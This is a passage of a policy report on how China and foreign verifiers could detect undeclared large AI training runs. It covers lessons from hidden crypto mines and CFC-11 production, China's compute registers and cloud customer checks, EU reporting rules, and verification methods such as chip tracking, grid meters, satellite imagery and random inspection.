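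It is less certain how much of this was due to the crackdown. Park and colleagues also tracked carbon tetrachloride and another gas associated with making CFC-11, and found that emissions of both had fallen one to two years earlier. Production may therefore have been declining before the ministry acted, perhaps because of the general campaign against polluting factories at the time. The exposure probably still helped, since restarting production would have been risky while scientists around the world were monitoring emissions.

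Even good air measurements reveal production only after a delay. In the Deqing case, the court calculated that only about three tonnes of the gas escaped during manufacture. Nearly all the rest went into foam, which will release it over decades. Large-scale production can therefore cause only a small rise in emissions, and the new production had gone on for about five years before anyone published the evidence.

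### The cases nobody found

The cases in Fuzhou, at the charging stations in Guangzhou and at the company in Deqing are known only because somebody found them, so they are a poor guide to how often local officials protect forbidden sites or how long such sites usually last. A city that hid a mine and paid its partners would not appear in any court record. Like the cotton in Xi'an's air monitors, the known cases probably also make concealment look clumsier than it usually is.

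Counting exposed cases doesn't help much either, since a higher count may only reflect more inspectors. A better approach is to compare two searches that don't share information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that network traffic reveals 60 mines in a province and power records reveal 40, and that 24 are on both lists. The power records have then caught 24 of the 60, or 40%. If they catch the same share of all mines, the total is

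N = 60 × 40 / 24 = 100

Together, the two searches found 76 different mines, so about 24 are still missing. Biologists estimate fish populations this way. The method assumes that a mine missed by one search is no more likely than the rest to be missed by the second. That is doubtful, because a careful operator will disguise both traffic and power use. In that case, more than 24 mines would be missing. Chinese provinces had the data to attempt this in 2021, but none appears to have published an estimate.

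The CFC-11 case avoids much of this problem because scientists measured total emissions. Gas from every factory entered the same atmosphere, whether or not an inspector had visited, so the scientists knew roughly how much was missing from the official reports before they had identified any culprits. When Beijing then announced a few dozen tonnes, outsiders could tell that this was too little to account for the gap.

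### Hidden chips compared with both

A large AI cluster would be harder to scatter than a mine. Mining machines hardly need to communicate with each other, unlike the chips in a large training run, so they work equally well alone in a basement or in a group of 100,000. Gigawatts of mining have survived, but much of it may be in small, scattered sites, so its survival doesn't prove that a 45-megawatt AI cluster would go unnoticed. Fuzhou is more worrying because it was one very large project that thousands of people knew about.

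In other ways, an AI cluster would be easier to hide. Miners can be detected when their machines contact a mining pool, whereas a developer can train a model without sending anything to an address that a regulator would recognise. Chuangshiji also had to pretend to be a cloud-computing business, and to stage a display for visitors who might know the difference, but an AI data centre already is one. Its operator could tell inspectors that the chips were serving customers when they were training a very large model, and would have to fake little else.

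The CFC-11 case offers foreign governments some encouragement. Scientists detected the breach from South Korea and Japan without access to Chinese sites or permission from Beijing, and Beijing responded even though it had reported nothing. But they could do so because the gas crossed the border and has no natural source. A training run releases no such gas, and the signs of activity at a data centre, such as heat and power use, look much the same for permitted work. The air samples also did not show whether the central government had known about the breach. A five-year delay is tolerable for the ozone layer, which recovers over decades, but a developer can finish a 90-day training run and copy the model long before that.

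Both cases suggest that Beijing can stop a forbidden activity quickly once it knows and cares about it. But mining began to return within months, while CFC-11 emissions from eastern China had fallen back to their earlier level by 2019. This may be mostly because foam makers had legal substitutes and miners had none. It probably also mattered that foreign scientists kept measuring the gas, whereas foreign governments have no treaty to invoke against Bitcoin mines and no particular reason to look for them.

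## Official records: what China's compute registers and customer checks cover

Data centres are legal in China, unlike cryptocurrency mines and CFC-11 factories, so their owners already report them to several government offices. None of these offices appears to enforce a limit on AI training. They collect information on how much compute the country has, where it is, how much of it is in use and how much electricity it consumes, and most of their forms cover little else.

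Much of the public evidence comes from Shanghai, whose industry commission publishes its letters to companies. Shanghai has a rich and capable government, so reporting elsewhere is probably no better and may be much worse. The table also includes a city system from Xiamen, a port in Fujian province.

| System | Who enters the data | Who checks it | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry ministry's yearly survey | Data-centre companies | No check described | Sites and their capacity |
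| Joint census of 31 March 2025 | Data-centre, cloud and telecom companies | Local offices, method not described | Capacity, chips, investment, rack occupancy |
| National Data Administration's monitoring platform | Connected facilities | No check described | Capacity and use |
| Automated monitoring due by the end of 2026 | Provinces and major compute companies | Unspecified data-quality checks | Compute resources |
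| Xiamen's city platform | Computing centres' own software | No check described | Capacity, use and customers |
| Energy inspections | Data-centre companies | Local inspectors | Electricity, type of server, declared kind of work |

### A yearly survey and a census

China's industry ministry wanted every site with more than 100 "standard racks" entered in an online national register for its 2024 survey, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于开展 2024 年本市算力资源摸底工作的通知* (2025). A standard rack is a unit of power equal to 2.5 kilowatts, so the threshold is 250 kilowatts. One cabinet of AI servers can draw 40 kilowatts, which would count as 16 standard racks.

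The survey's 250-kilowatt threshold is low. A site that size can run fewer than 200 H200s, which would take about 40 years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. An owner would have to split the example cluster of 32,000 chips across more than 160 sites to keep it out of the survey. The survey's weakness is that companies fill it in themselves. Shanghai gave them a week and described no check on their answers. The online form did improve on the previous round, when the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2024) collected forms by e-mail and on stamped paper.

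In spring 2025 the state planner (the NDRC), the industry ministry and the National Data Administration ordered a joint census of compute as it stood at midnight on 31 March. Under Shanghai's census notice, companies had to report investment, capacity, the number of chips and the share that were Chinese. The notice covered working sites, sites under construction and planned sites. Companies had five days to deliver two stamped paper copies and a USB stick.

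The notice made each company primarily responsible for its own figures and promised a system for tracing errors and holding people to account, but it did not mention fines or recounts. It also barred companies from changing a figure after submission, except in special circumstances. That might deter a company from replacing an accurate figure with a more convenient one, but it also discourages companies from correcting honest mistakes, which were common in the first reports in Beijing's trial carbon market.

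Shanghai also forbade companies to leak or sell census data to any organisation or individual. If a foreign government asked a Chinese cloud company for a copy of its census return, the company would probably need Beijing's permission to hand it over.

Neither notice mentions customers or what the chips are used for. Even if everyone had answered the census honestly, Beijing would have learned where a 10^26 run could take place, but not whether one had taken place.

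### What the 72% leaves out

The ministry's online register is part of its China Computing Power Platform, which provinces join by connecting their own platforms. Henan built its platform early, and by September 2024 it held information on 84 computing centres, according to Huanqiu's *中国算力平台(河南)将在2024中国算力大会上正式开通* (2024). *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform* (Zhu, 2025) reported that ten provinces, including Shanghai and Xinjiang, had connected by August 2025, and that the plan was to connect all 31 by 2028.

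In January 2026, the ministry sped up its schedule and ordered automated monitoring of compute in all 31 provinces and at major compute companies by the end of the year, in two batches, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The order calls for checks on data quality, but it is not clear who will carry them out. Automation made a large difference to air pollution figures, but those came from instruments that measured the air, while the compute readings will presumably come from the operators' own management software.

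The National Data Administration runs a separate monitoring platform at the Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen. It shows real-time data on where compute is and how heavily customers use it, according to People's Daily's *How is China Building a National Integrated Computing Power Network?* (2026). It covers the ten main data-centre clusters in the national hubs and some sites elsewhere. At the end of 2025 it monitored 1,129 facilities, Global Times reported, out of perhaps 7,000 licensed computing centres of all kinds.

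This is the platform that had connected 72% of China's AI compute by March 2026. The 72% is

coverage = M / K

where M is the capacity connected to the platform (1,370 exaflops) and K is the official national total (1,880 exaflops). The missing 510 exaflops would be enough for 16 clusters of 32,000 chips, but officials know about them, since otherwise they couldn't have included them in K. A cluster that nobody has declared is in neither M nor K. If owners were hiding another 100 exaflops, true coverage would be 69%, and the official figure would still be 72%. Coverage could reach 100% while the hidden chips stayed hidden.

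A platform's coverage also depends on which facilities connect to it. Shanghai's city platform managed nearly 20,000 of the city's 120,000 petaflops in January 2026, or about a sixth, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Computing power paradigm shift spurs Shanghai's AI infrastructure push* (2026). In June, the city's data bureau and communications administration invited more suppliers to apply. Those that joined had to report the type and amount of their compute and serve local customers. In return, the city offered to recommend them to customers and possibly fund them if results were good.

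That offer should appeal to a half-empty computing centre, but a developer that uses all its own chips has much less to gain from it. The industry ministry's 2025 interconnection plan gives each pool of compute a code showing its owner, sector, location, type and specification. It has a similar limit because it applies only to "public" compute, which broadly means capacity available to outside users. Systems designed for trading may therefore cover small local centres best and miss some of the large private clusters that could complete a 10^26 run. The January order might close this gap, since it includes major compute companies by name, or at least by category.

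### What counts as use

Chinese officials care a great deal about how much of a data centre is in use, but they measure it in several ways. The 60% target and the 50% cutoff for large new projects, both from a 2024 plan for greener data centres, refer to rack occupancy, the share of cabinets that contain running equipment. A cabinet counts as occupied even if its chips are almost idle.

Xiamen defines the use of a computing centre as the share of its compute that customers have rented. A centre with 100 petaflops that rents out 50 reports 50%, even if the customers leave the chips idle. Xiamen separately collects the share of time the chips are busy.

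Suppose a centre has equipment running in 90% of its racks, has rented out 60% of its chips, and its customers keep those chips busy a third of the time. It could truthfully report 90%, 60% or 20% as its utilisation rate. This probably explains some of the disagreement over idle centres. It also means a city can meet Beijing's target by filling racks with machines, whether or not anyone needs them.

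For a compute rule, only the share of time the chips are busy is very useful as evidence of training, and even that can mislead. A chip can register as busy every second while completing only 40% of the operations it could perform.

### Xiamen's daily returns

Xiamen's system would collect far more than the national surveys. The city's technical specification of November 2025 describes the data that each computing centre should send to the city platform every day, including the brand, model and speed of each AI chip and the server that holds it. The centre would give each customer's name, industry and unified social credit code, the number that identifies a Chinese organisation. It would also report how much compute the customer rented that day, with Nvidia and Chinese chips listed separately, and hourly readings of how busy the chips, memory and network were. Another part of the specification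 covers contracts and lists codes for how the customer will use the compute.

A regulator could use these records to put a ceiling on how much computation a customer had done:

C ≤ Σ P × u × 3,600

P is the speed of the rented chips in operations per second, u is the share of each hour in which they were busy, and the sum runs over all the hours of the rental. A customer that rents 100 petaflops for 90 days and keeps the chips busy 85% of the time can have done at most 6.6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of what DeepSeek used for V3. If every city collected the same data, Beijing could use a customer's credit code to add up its use across the country, which would reveal a developer that had split one run across four provinces under its own name.

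At least one Chinese city's form already has the fields that a compute rule would need. The specification shows only what the city asked for, so it can't establish whether the centres fill in those fields honestly, or at all. The centres encrypt and sign each message, which protects it from outsiders and lets the platform check where it came from. But the operator's own program enters the numbers, so if it leaves out a hall full of chips, the platform still receives a properly signed message.

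The chip numbers in the specification's examples also look like software-generated codes, not manufacturers' serial numbers. An operator could give a chip a new code at any time. With serial numbers, a regulator could check the list against the seller's invoices and notice if two centres claimed the same chip.

The data also goes to the city, which gives Xiamen's officials better information about private centres than most local governments have. But when the city owns the centre, its officials decide what Beijing finds out, unless the ministry's automated monitoring collects the same records directly.

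### Inspectors with electricity bills

Energy inspectors are the only officials in the table who clearly visit data centres and compare what companies report with physical evidence. According to China Electronics News (2026), the industry ministry told provinces in 2026 to inspect computing facilities along with steelworks, cement plants and other heavy energy users, and in principle to cover all the companies concerned by the end of 2027.

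Under the ministry's 2024 manual for inspecting data centres, the operator measures its own electricity use and files a report. A local inspection agency checks the report for gaps and contradictions and then visits the site. Inspectors examine the meters and their calibration certificates, compare the figures with original records and bills, and copy or photograph the evidence. Provincial officials then send a summary to the ministry. The manual covers large data centres and other major energy users, with a suggested minimum of 10 million kilowatt-hours a year, about what 800 H200s would use running all year.

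The main thing inspectors calculate is power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity / electricity used by the computing equipment

A PUE of 1.3 means that cooling and other overheads add 30% to the electricity used for computing. This ratio makes it harder to hide the electricity used by undeclared chips. Suppose a centre's declared machines draw 10 megawatts and the whole site draws 13. If the operator secretly adds chips that draw 5 megawatts, the site's total rises to about 19.5. Leaving the new chips out of the computing figure would raise the PUE to 1.95, well above the national target of less than 1.5, and invite questions. It would be safer for the operator to include their electricity in that figure and leave the chips out of the equipment count. Inspectors could still notice that the declared machines shouldn't need so much power, but the manual's instructions cover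 checking meters and not counting chips.

On the form, the operator also states what kind of work the data centre does. The suggested answers include "AI training" and "AI inference" (running a finished model). This is the closest the national records come to describing workloads, but the operator gives one answer for the whole site. An operator could truthfully write "AI training" whether the site had trained a hundred small models or one very large one.

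The form's questions about electricity would help an investigator more, because grid companies keep their own records of the answers. The operator has to name the substations that supply the site, state the capacity of its transformers and give its monthly electricity use. A city that helped an operator under-report on the form would also need the grid company to cooperate, or would have to rely on nobody checking the grid company's records.

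Shanghai's plans for 2026 show how such a campaign works. In August, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization published *上海市经济信息化委关于组织开展 2026 年度工业节能监察工作的通知* (2026), which names 17 computing facilities due for closer examination and 94 with more than 800 standard racks that had to report against energy limits. Eight hundred standard racks amount to 2 megawatts, enough for about 1,500 H200s, and a site that size could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek V3's in two months. The notice bans hiding, forging or altering data, but officials will choose which sites to visit after reading the companies' own reports, so an operator whose false report looks ordinary may never be inspected.

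The lists show that the inspectors' position can be awkward. Two of the 94 entries are buildings of an AI computing centre belonging to INESA, so a city office will be checking a company the city owns. Another 28 belong to the three national carriers, which the city doesn't control. Five of the 17 facilities due for closer examination are data centres of GDS, which leases space to customers who often bring their own machines. For those sites, the lists name GDS but not the owners of the chips.

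Unusually, the lists are public, so anyone abroad can read the names of more than 100 computing facilities in one Chinese city and look for them in satellite images. This can rule out many ordinary buildings, though it will not reveal a secret cluster.

### Little to lose by reporting

Most of these systems exist to help officials plan and companies sell. Shanghai told companies that the census would improve where compute is located and match supply with demand, and CCTV described the purpose of the automated monitoring in much the same way. The energy inspections enforce limits on efficiency, not on the amount of compute. In the reporting model from the theory section, the gain from reporting an extra exaflops (g) is larger than the loss (h), so most owners have more reason to overstate their compute than to hide it.

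A complete register in 2026 would therefore be weak evidence that owners would keep it complete under a limit, much as the income people state on loan applications is weak evidence of their honesty on tax returns. The reporting habits, the software and a list of buildings that owners could not easily hide would carry over to a compute rule, but owners' willingness to report might not.

In April 2025 the census recorded how many chips companies had and what share of them were Chinese. By November, Beijing had told state-funded centres that were less than 30% complete to remove foreign chips. Nothing suggests that regulators used the census to find those centres, but a manager who had answered honestly in April might well disclose less next time.

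Beijing could reassure owners by promising not to use their answers against them. The Statistics Law already does this for official statistical surveys, requiring truthful answers but barring any non-statistical use of information that identifies a respondent. The National Data Administration reminded participants of this in its 2025 survey of data resources. The factory survey behind the study of river pollution had similar protection.

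Shanghai's census notice did not mention the Statistics Law, so it is unclear whether companies had this protection. If Beijing extended the protection to compute, it would probably get more accurate totals, but it could not use a company's return to show that the company had broken a rule. It would need a separate declaration to enforce its rules, and owners would have a strong incentive to make that declaration match their return.

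### Real names in the cloud

China already requires cloud providers to identify their customers. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires internet access providers to obtain a user's real identity and refuse service without it. In December 2022, a law against telecom and online fraud explicitly extended this duty to server hosting and cloud services. A company usually proves its identity with its business licence and unified social credit code.

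The duty to check customers has no size threshold and applies to Chinese customers as well as foreign ones. On paper, it goes further than the American proposals, but its main purpose is to help the police trace fraudsters and people who publish forbidden material. The provider learns which company signed the contract but doesn't have to find out who controls that company or what it is training.

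Beijing could supply part of the missing information. To fight money laundering, China has required companies since November 2024 to tell the government which people ultimately own or control them, with exceptions for some small firms. If regulators combined those filings with cloud providers' customer lists, they could discover, for example, that four small customers in four provinces belonged to the same person. There is no public sign that they do this for compute. The comparison would also fail if the owner on file was a cousin or an employee standing in for someone else, which is an old way to hide ownership.

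Resellers make identification harder. A cloud provider may know perfectly well that it has rented 2,000 chips to a trading company, which has rented them to a second trading company, which has rented them to a developer. Each seller should have a record of its own customer, so a regulator has to follow the chain one contract at a time. If each record is accurate with probability q and there are n contracts in the chain, the chance of reaching the real user is

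qⁿ

If q is 0.9, the chance is 90% for a direct customer and 73% for one at the end of three contracts. These numbers are invented. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but someone who sets up a chain to hide will make sure at least one record is false.

In 2017 China's industry ministry banned data-centre and internet-access companies from subletting network addresses and bandwidth to other companies that would use them to run the same kind of business. The ban did not cover AI chips, and Chinese policy now encourages companies to trade compute.

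A newer scheme tries to identify resellers. On 6 February 2026 the ministry called for a network of regional and industry "nodes" through which companies can find and rent compute (Li, 2026). Under the plan, resellers must register and pass an identity check before they can trade on the nodes. Local companies and institutions will run the marketplaces, while the provincial communications administrations will run one system that gives each pool of compute a code and another that monitors activity. The monitoring covers suppliers, platforms, resale and the applications that use the compute, and the results go to a national node.

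Jiangsu's search for cryptocurrency miners suggested that this division of labour is sensible. But the plan governs only trade through the nodes. Two companies that want to avoid detection can sign a private contract, and the scheme would provide no information about them even if it successfully registered honest resellers.

Customer checks also miss developers that use their own chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts a company that supplies compute to its own AI researchers as a provider, so that it can't escape the rules by calling the work internal. This matters in China, where Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance all build AI models and run clouds. Under such a rule, Alibaba's cloud business would have to report Alibaba's model developers as a customer. It would already know who they were, so the regulator would only have to judge whether its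 reports were true.

### What America proposed

Heim and colleagues suggest that cloud providers should secure AI systems against theft, record who uses how much compute, verify customers' identities and some facts about their work, and cut off customers that break the rules. They compare cloud providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding to some of them, and with banks, which do similar work to combat money laundering.

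They argue that providers could do much of this with information they already have. Every provider has billing records and basic data on how customers use its hardware, which are probably enough to tell whether a job is large-scale training and how much compute it has used, without reading the customer's code. Providers can't currently check finer details, such as what data went into a model or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives them access. The researchers also list evasion as an unsolved problem, and it has probably become harder to solve since 2024, as more of the training process has come to look like ordinary use.

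The American government took up a small part of this agenda. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to plans for cloud providers to identify their foreign customers and report foreigners who trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department published a draft rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to the American customers who use the most computing power, since a domestic developer could just as well produce a dangerous model.

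The Commerce Department doesn't appear to have completed its rule for foreign cloud customers. Trump signed an order on identifying these customers in January 2021, at the end of his first term, and it stayed in force when he revoked Biden's order. The November 2026 restriction on renting advanced chips abroad to Chinese customers is meant to keep compute from China. None of these measures requires anyone to tell the US government when an American company rents a huge cluster in Texas.

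China identifies every customer but doesn't ask how much they train. The United States planned to ask about large training runs, but only when the customer was foreign. A treaty based on customer checks would therefore need both governments to ask all customers about large training runs, which neither does now.

### The same gaps in Europe

Comparing China with the European Union helps show whether the gaps in China's registers come from local officials protecting their investments, because the EU also requires data centres to report but has quite different politics. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report every year to a European database. Sites used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

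The European threshold equals 200 Chinese standard racks, twice the threshold in China's yearly survey. Operators above the European threshold report their floor area, installed power, electricity and water use, waste heat and some measures of server and storage capacity. They don't have to report how many AI chips they have, who their customers are or what those customers compute. China's 2025 census covered chips in more detail.

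In the first round of European reporting, too, many data centres that should have taken part did not, though nobody seriously suspects local officials of protecting them. Compliance with new reporting duties is often poor at first because some operators haven't heard of them and others don't expect a penalty. A similar number of missing sites in a Chinese register would not by itself be evidence of local protection.

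The EU covers training runs under a different law, the AI Act, which requires developers to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training passes 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers calculate the figure themselves, and the law doesn't link it to the data-centre database. Beijing had completed filings for 748 generative AI services by the end of 2025, according to Global Times, but the filing system mainly concerns content and training data and isn't known to require developers to report how much compute they used.

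China and Europe therefore both lack data on customers and workloads. Their governments have built registers of data centres to manage electricity and investment, which doesn't require knowing who is training what. China's particular problem is checking what operators report. In Europe, the local authority seldom owns the data centre, and journalists, courts and rival companies can pursue a false report without the mayor's permission. A Chinese city may own the centre, inspect it and pass its figures to higher levels of government, so a false answer is more likely to go uncorrected, even if Beijing adds questions to the form.

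## Technical analyses: what could be checked without trusting local officials

New questions on a form help only if Beijing can check the answers against evidence that local officials can't alter. A mayor has no control over Nvidia's invoices or a foreign satellite, and little over a meter owned by a national grid company. Researchers have proposed many such checks, mostly for a treaty between governments that don't trust each other, and they rarely mention local officials. But a check that works against a hostile state should also work against a city, and some checks that a state could defeat may be good enough for Beijing to use on mayors.

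*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared computations happened as described, that they follow the rules, that declared data centres aren't also doing undeclared work, and that no undeclared data centres exist. A cheat has to get past only one of these checks, so the whole system is about as reliable as the weakest of them.

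The table shows who controls each measurement. "Exists" means the technique works today, not that anyone uses it to enforce a compute rule in China.

| Check | Who controls the measurement | Status | Use to Beijing | Use to a foreign verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of foreign chips | Foreign sellers, customs | Exists | Good, except for smuggled chips | Good, except for smuggled chips |
| Sales of Chinese chips | Chinese chip makers | Exists | Good | Only if Beijing shares the records |
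| Power meters | Grid companies | Exists | Good | Only if Beijing shares the readings |
| Satellite and thermal images | Whoever owns the satellite | Exists | Good for large sites | Good for large sites |
| On-site inspection | Whoever picks the site and the inspector | Exists | Good | Needs Beijing's consent |
| Cameras and seals | Whoever keeps the footage and checks the seals | Exists in nuclear plants | Good for counting chips | Needs Beijing's consent |
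| Security features in chips | The chip maker | Partly exists | Possible fairly soon | Design |
| Sensors attached to chips | Whoever builds and inspects them | Design | Design | Design |

### One run on ten sites

Suppose a developer wants to complete the example run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days without anyone noticing. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run needs about 32,000 chips. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, they would draw 45 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* supports that assumption. It estimates that a Google site in Nebraska has as much compute as 199,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip with the same top speed as the H200) and 237 megawatts for its computing equipment. That is 1.2 kilowatts per chip, or about 1.4 after adding a fifth for cooling. Most Chinese chips would need more power.

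The developer could spread the chips over ten sites, each with 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts of power, though training would be somewhat slower and need extra network equipment. Each site would still be at 18 times the 250-kilowatt threshold for registration in China's yearly survey, so an owner who left one out could hardly claim that it was too small to count.

About 510 exaflops of computing power were outside the national monitoring platform in March 2026, enough in total for about sixteen such runs at once. This isn't evidence that anyone has done one, and much of that capacity may be at sites too small or too busy for one. A developer could also do the run at a monitored site, because the platform shows how heavily customers use the chips, not what they compute.

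The example run's 32 exaflops are 1.2% of the computing power China had in September 2026, so a national count that is off by 2% could miss the entire cluster.

Better algorithms will also make such a run smaller. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability has fallen by a factor of three each year. The paper, which contains a complete draft treaty, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence. If the trend continues, a model that takes 45 megawatts for 90 days now will take 15 megawatts in a year and 5 in two years. The developer would then no longer need to spread the run across ten sites to keep each one small.

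### Following the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than looking for secret data centres. Secret data centres may be hard to find, and developers can link several small ones, but only a few companies make advanced chips. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024), many steps in making AI chips are done by only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear exports has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes a registry that gives every advanced chip a unique number and records each change of owner, along with random audits.

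With good sales records, a verifier could estimate the number of hidden chips by subtraction:

H = S + M − D − W

Outsiders could estimate the number of undeclared chips in China by adding the chips sold legally to those smuggled in, then subtracting those declared and those scrapped. City officials can falsify the declarations, but they have little influence over the number sold legally. The main problem is that the number smuggled is so uncertain. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. The low figure would be enough for three clusters of 32,000 chips and the high one for 31, so the calculation can't reveal whether one cluster is missing. Illegal CFC-11 was easier for scientists to detect because the gas mixes into the atmosphere, which outsiders can sample.

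Public sources give foreigners only a rough total of China's AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. It could trace another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Beijing's own total for June 2026 is equivalent to about 2.2 million H200s. The two figures probably cover different dates and kinds of chip, but outsiders could not notice 32,000 missing chips from such a rough count. Intelligence agencies presumably know more.

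Beijing has ordered state-funded data centres to use Chinese chips. As these replace American chips, it should become easier for the central government to check on its cities, but harder for foreigners to check on the central government. Records of a city's purchases from Nvidia are held by the seller and the US export-control office, which are both outside China's control. If the city buys from Huawei instead, the central government can demand the invoice, but the US government can't.

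This also weakens a common argument that chip tracking is practical. Koopmanschap and Barten consider tracking technically feasible because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the special memory those processors need, and one Dutch firm makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. None of these five companies is in mainland China. The more chips China can make without them, the more a foreign verifier would need inspectors in Chinese factories. The draft treaty provides for such inspectors.

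A sales record also shows who bought a chip but not where it is now. The draft treaty would therefore have each government submit a register every 90 days listing the location, type, number and, where possible, serial numbers of the chips in every cluster larger than 16 H100s. With the power assumption used above, a cluster of that size draws about 22 kilowatts, less than a tenth of the threshold in China's yearly survey. Owners would need approval to move chips and would have to give 14 days' notice. Chips reported as broken would count as working until officials had overseen their destruction, since otherwise an owner could report working chips as broken and move them elsewhere.

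Financial records could also reveal large chip purchases. Baker and colleagues give a price of $30,000 for an H100, so 32,000 of them would cost nearly $1 billion. A local state company would find it hard to keep such a purchase out of its accounts, though it could record the chips as ordinary servers. Auditors from Beijing might notice the false entry if they compared the company's accounts with the supplier's.

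### Reading the meters

Two companies owned by the central government, State Grid and China Southern Power Grid, deliver electricity to most of China. Their meters are probably Beijing's best existing check on city governments, because the companies use them for billing and lose revenue if a reading is too low. But in western Inner Mongolia, which includes the computing hub at Hohhot, the regional government owns the grid company, so a ministry checking on officials there would have to get its readings from a company that answers to them.

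An AI cluster tends to draw about the same power day and night, while an office building uses much less after hours. Looking for steady loads narrows the search, but it doesn't identify AI. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and large hospitals also have steady loads of around 10 megawatts. At 1 megawatt, the list also includes hotels, supermarkets and cold stores. A 4.5-megawatt site would be one of a great many such customers.

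Beijing could take the grid companies' list of customers with steady power use, cross off registered data centres and known factories, and inspect the rest. It would need the raw meter readings, not a city's classification of them, because in Fuzhou the power use was real but the city had moved it into another category. The draft treaty suggests visiting every aluminium smelter to check that none has been secretly converted into a data centre. That is feasible because there are few smelters, but it would not work for cold stores, which are too numerous to visit.

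A yearly consumption limit could also miss a short run. Over 90 days, a site drawing 4.5 megawatts uses

4,500 kW × 24 × 90 ≈ 9.7 million kilowatt-hours

That is just under 10 million a year, the suggested minimum for China's energy inspections of data centres. A site that ran all year would use about four times the minimum, so the developer could stay below it only by leaving expensive chips idle for nine months. Monthly readings would remove this loophole.

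A site with its own generators might not appear in the grid's records. Koopmanschap and Barten think this makes it fairly easy to hide a site of any size from power monitoring. It is probably harder than they suggest for a site that has to run for months, since generators need regular fuel deliveries, and solar panels take up a lot of land and don't work at night. But the deliveries and panels would appear in other companies' records or in satellite images, so a verifier who checked only the grid's records would miss them.

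A foreign government would get meter readings only from Beijing. Scher and colleagues expect governments to share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive, but a government willing to hide a cluster could delete that customer's readings before sharing the data. The foreign verifier would need to read some meters directly or compare the figures with power lines and substations visible in satellite images.

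### Looking from above

Satellite imagery is one of the few checks that a foreign government can use without asking China. Beijing can also use it without asking city officials, as its natural resources ministry already does to find illegal construction.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 megawatts and may fail below that. The main clue is cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt data centre can fit on about 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers that would look odd on an ordinary building of that size. In the United States, 3% of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones. At 1 megawatt, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. A cluster of 100 H100s is small enough to fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

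The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single study, in which an image classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 megawatts. There is no test result near 4.5 megawatts, so we can't be very confident whether a satellite would detect the ten sites in the example. A single building holding all 32,000 chips would almost certainly be recognisable, unless the owner had disguised it.

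Searching a whole country for data centres is also harder than recognising one in a picture. As an invented example, if a province has 100,000 large buildings and the software wrongly flags one in 500, somebody would have to rule out 200 false leads.

Open-source trackers use public information to monitor large data centres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* follows the largest sites, and Epoch AI combines images with permits, company documents and a model of cooling equipment. But Epoch AI says it may miss data centres below 100 megawatts, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Even the 45-megawatt version of the example is below that size. Epoch AI also says that a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal who uses it. It knows that Google owns the chips in Omaha, but it calls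 its guess that Google DeepMind uses them "speculative", although the site is in the United States, where researchers can read the regulatory filings.

Thermal images can help show whether the machines are on. SatVu, a satellite company, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its images, which show details down to 3.5 metres, reveal when a data centre starts work and whether only part of it is running. SatVu sells these images to investors, so it has an incentive to be optimistic about them. Even if the claim is right, a hot roof shows only that the chips are busy.

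### Sending inspectors by lot

Physical inspection needs no new technology. Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres and counting chips, while most other methods in their report need years of research.

Beijing can't visit every site often, so it would have to pick some of them. If k of N sites are breaking a rule and inspectors visit n sites drawn at random, the chance of finding at least one violator is approximately

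P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^k

China's monitoring platform covered 1,129 facilities at the end of 2025. If 5 out of 1,000 facilities were breaking the rules, randomly inspecting 100 would have about a 41% chance of finding at least one violator. Inspectors would have to visit about 450, nearly half, to raise that chance to 95%. Random inspection is therefore good at catching common violations but not rare ones, which may matter most for compute.

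The formula assumes that inspectors recognise every violation. If they miss half, the 41% drops to 23%. It also assumes the violation is still there when they arrive. If the 100 inspections are spread evenly over a year, only about 25 fall within a 90-day training run, and the chance of visiting at least one of the five during the run is about 12%.

Splitting the run across ten registered sites would raise the chance that 100 visits reach at least one of them to 65%. But the inspectors might find nothing wrong, because they would see 3,200 declared chips there working for a paying customer. The lottery would never select unregistered sites.

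Beijing should therefore also send inspectors who don't depend on the city government to suspicious sites, such as those whose meters show more power use than their declared chips need.

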